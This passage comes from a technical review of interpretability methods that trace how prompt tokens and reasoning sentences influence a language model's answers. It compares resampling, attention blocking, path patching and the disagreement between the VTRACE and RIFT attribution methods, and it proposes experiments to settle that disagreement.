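If the target is the whole response, teacher forcing does register the 12 through its direct effect on the first line of working, as DeltaTrace does. But detecting that effect doesn't require tracing any chains, so a good deletion score isn't proof that the 12 affected the answer through the working. The score can still reflect chains through hidden states, because the model recomputes every response token's hidden state from the changed prompt.

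This limitation matters most for CAGE, whose edges describe how earlier sentences affected the choice of later ones. Walker and Ewetz's deletion test also scores the original output. It shows that CAGE finds prompt sentences that matter for that output, but it doesn't show whether the model would have made the different choices that the graph implies.

### Letting the model write again

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured influence through the text by letting the model rewrite its reasoning. They used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition maths problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response, averaging 144 sentences in length.

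They measured a sentence's importance by sampling 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. From the first group, they kept only those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning, judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings. They then computed the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of final answers. A sentence counts as important if writing something else in its place changes which answers the model tends to reach.

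Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier step, were consistently more important than recalled facts or calculations. In an older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, calculations mattered most. Both results make sense because a calculation supplies a number that the answer needs, but the model may have been bound to do that calculation once it had chosen a plan.

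One problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was initially on course to answer 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model wrote a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply. The forced-answer test missed this change because the model had not yet done the conversion. Teacher forcing would also miss much of the plan's effect, because the plan changed the answer through the text it led the model to write.

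Resampling takes a lot of compute, and its estimates are noisy. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average response needs 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens. If half of the continuations are correct, the estimated accuracy at one sentence has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A sentence can also score low even if it was important in the original response, because the model may find another way to the same answer. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary and acknowledge that they don't fully handle such cases.

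The experiment changes sentences in the reasoning, whereas CAGE and VTRACE mostly rank parts of the prompt. But one could test a prompt the same way by replacing a number, sampling new responses, and comparing their answers with those from the original prompt. Comparing this effect with the teacher-forced result for the same replacement would show how much of it depends on new words in the response.

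### Cutting edges and routes

Bogdan and colleagues also ran a test that needs less computation on the same responses. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence while the text stayed the same. These changes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.20 with the sentence-to-sentence effects measured by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since resampling is noisy and the two tests measure partly different things. Still, blocking attention is a weak guide to what happens when the model rewrites its reasoning. The attention a sentence received from 16 selected heads was also a weak guide, with a correlation of 0.22 with the sentence's effect on later text.

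The blocking test is described as a measure of direct effects, but it also includes some indirect ones. Suppose we want to measure the effect of sentence 12 on sentence 43. If no later sentence can read sentence 12, then sentences 13 to 42 lose its information too, and sentence 43 can't get it from their hidden states. Blocking only sentence 43 from reading sentence 12 would cut just the direct edge. Comparing the effects of the two blocks would give an estimate of the indirect influence through hidden states, with only two extra forward passes for each pair. The estimate would be too high if either route alone could supply the information, because blocking only the direct route would then have no effect.

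Blocking t from reading u is too broad a test of the route from s through u to t, because it also removes information at u that has nothing to do with s. Path patching avoids this by running the model with s replaced, saving the key and value vectors at u, and inserting them into the original run only where t reads u. If the prediction at t changes, information about s can reach t through u. This is close to what an indirect edge in a graph is meant to represent. The test would also detect when the head that reads u ignores the part that came from s.

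All of these interventions have side effects. If a token receives 0.6 of a head's attention, blocking it before the softmax multiplies the weights on the remaining tokens by 2.5. Removing its contribution after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged but makes the head's output unusually small or large. Blocking a different token with a similar attention weight provides a control, which FlowTracer's masking experiment lacked.

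### Why VTRACE and RIFT disagree

The experiments behind the two methods differ in almost every respect.

| | VTRACE | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | One node per token, layers averaged | One node per token and layer |
| Edge weight | How far the source's vector points along the receiving token's update | Attention averaged over heads, plus a residual share |
| Input | An image and a question | Text of up to 307 tokens |
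| Response | Written reasoning and an answer, up to 2,048 tokens | One token |
| Target | The whole response | The position that predicts the answer |
| Test | Deletion and insertion in up to 20 groups | Replacement of single tokens |
| Comparison with position alone | None | Token distance |

"Adding up all paths" also means different things across the papers. Jin and colleagues tested rollout, attention flow and effective resistance on a layered graph, but they did not test any score on a token graph. VTRACE multiplies a token's outgoing influence by one plus its incoming influence, and the second factor counteracts the preference for early tokens.

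Suppose every edge has weight a, the source is at position r, and the target is at position t. By the walk formula from the section on early tokens, the outgoing influence is a(1 + a)^(t − r − 1), which is larger for earlier sources. The incoming factor is (1 + a)^(r − 1), which is larger for later ones. Their product is

a(1 + a)^(t − 2),

which doesn't depend on r. With equal weights, VTRACE therefore gives every prompt token the same score, while the all-path scores that Jin and colleagues tested rank the tokens from earliest to latest.

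If every token spreads a total weight of 1 equally over all earlier tokens, the cancellation is only partial. Token 1 has 100 times the outgoing influence of token 100, and the incoming factor reduces this ratio to about 16. So VTRACE is partly protected from the problem that Jin and colleagues describe, but how much depends on the real weights.

The length of the response probably matters too. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, the answer comes straight after the question, and the model can usually get it from the prompt in one jump. In Yuan and colleagues' long responses, direct weights give 22% of a generated token's credit to the token just before it and 58% to the last 20 tokens. When all paths are summed, the token just before gets 5%, and tokens more than 20 positions back get 75%. Direct weights may therefore contain too little information about the prompt to rank its parts well, so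 longer paths would have more to add.

A third possibility is that VTRACE's tests penalize positional scores less. Rollout, which was strongly positional in Jin and colleagues' experiments, came second of eight methods at restoring image patches on MMMU and MMMU-Pro. Patches are usually ordered from top to bottom, so a ranking that follows position restores whole strips of the picture, which the model may interpret more easily than scattered patches. Rollout may also be less positional on images. Ranking the patches by position alone would show whether position is enough for a good score. VTRACE's calibration limits how far position could help when image and text compete, because it fixes the total share of each.

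Separating these explanations requires running both methods on the same responses. Suitable questions would be ones the model can answer either immediately or after written reasoning. The experiment would compare six rankings. Four would come from VTRACE's matrix: direct weights, the best single route, outgoing influence alone and the full score. The other two would be RIFT on the layered graph and a ranking by position. Each ranking would be tested with single replacements, deletion with the response fixed, and regeneration, first with only the answer as the target and then with the whole response.

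If the conflict comes from response length, the sum over all paths should start to outperform the best single route as the reasoning gets longer, whichever test is used. If it comes from the tests, the methods' ranking should change between replacement and deletion on the same prompts. If it comes from VTRACE's incoming factor, the outgoing influence alone should correlate with token position and predict poorly, while the full score should do neither.
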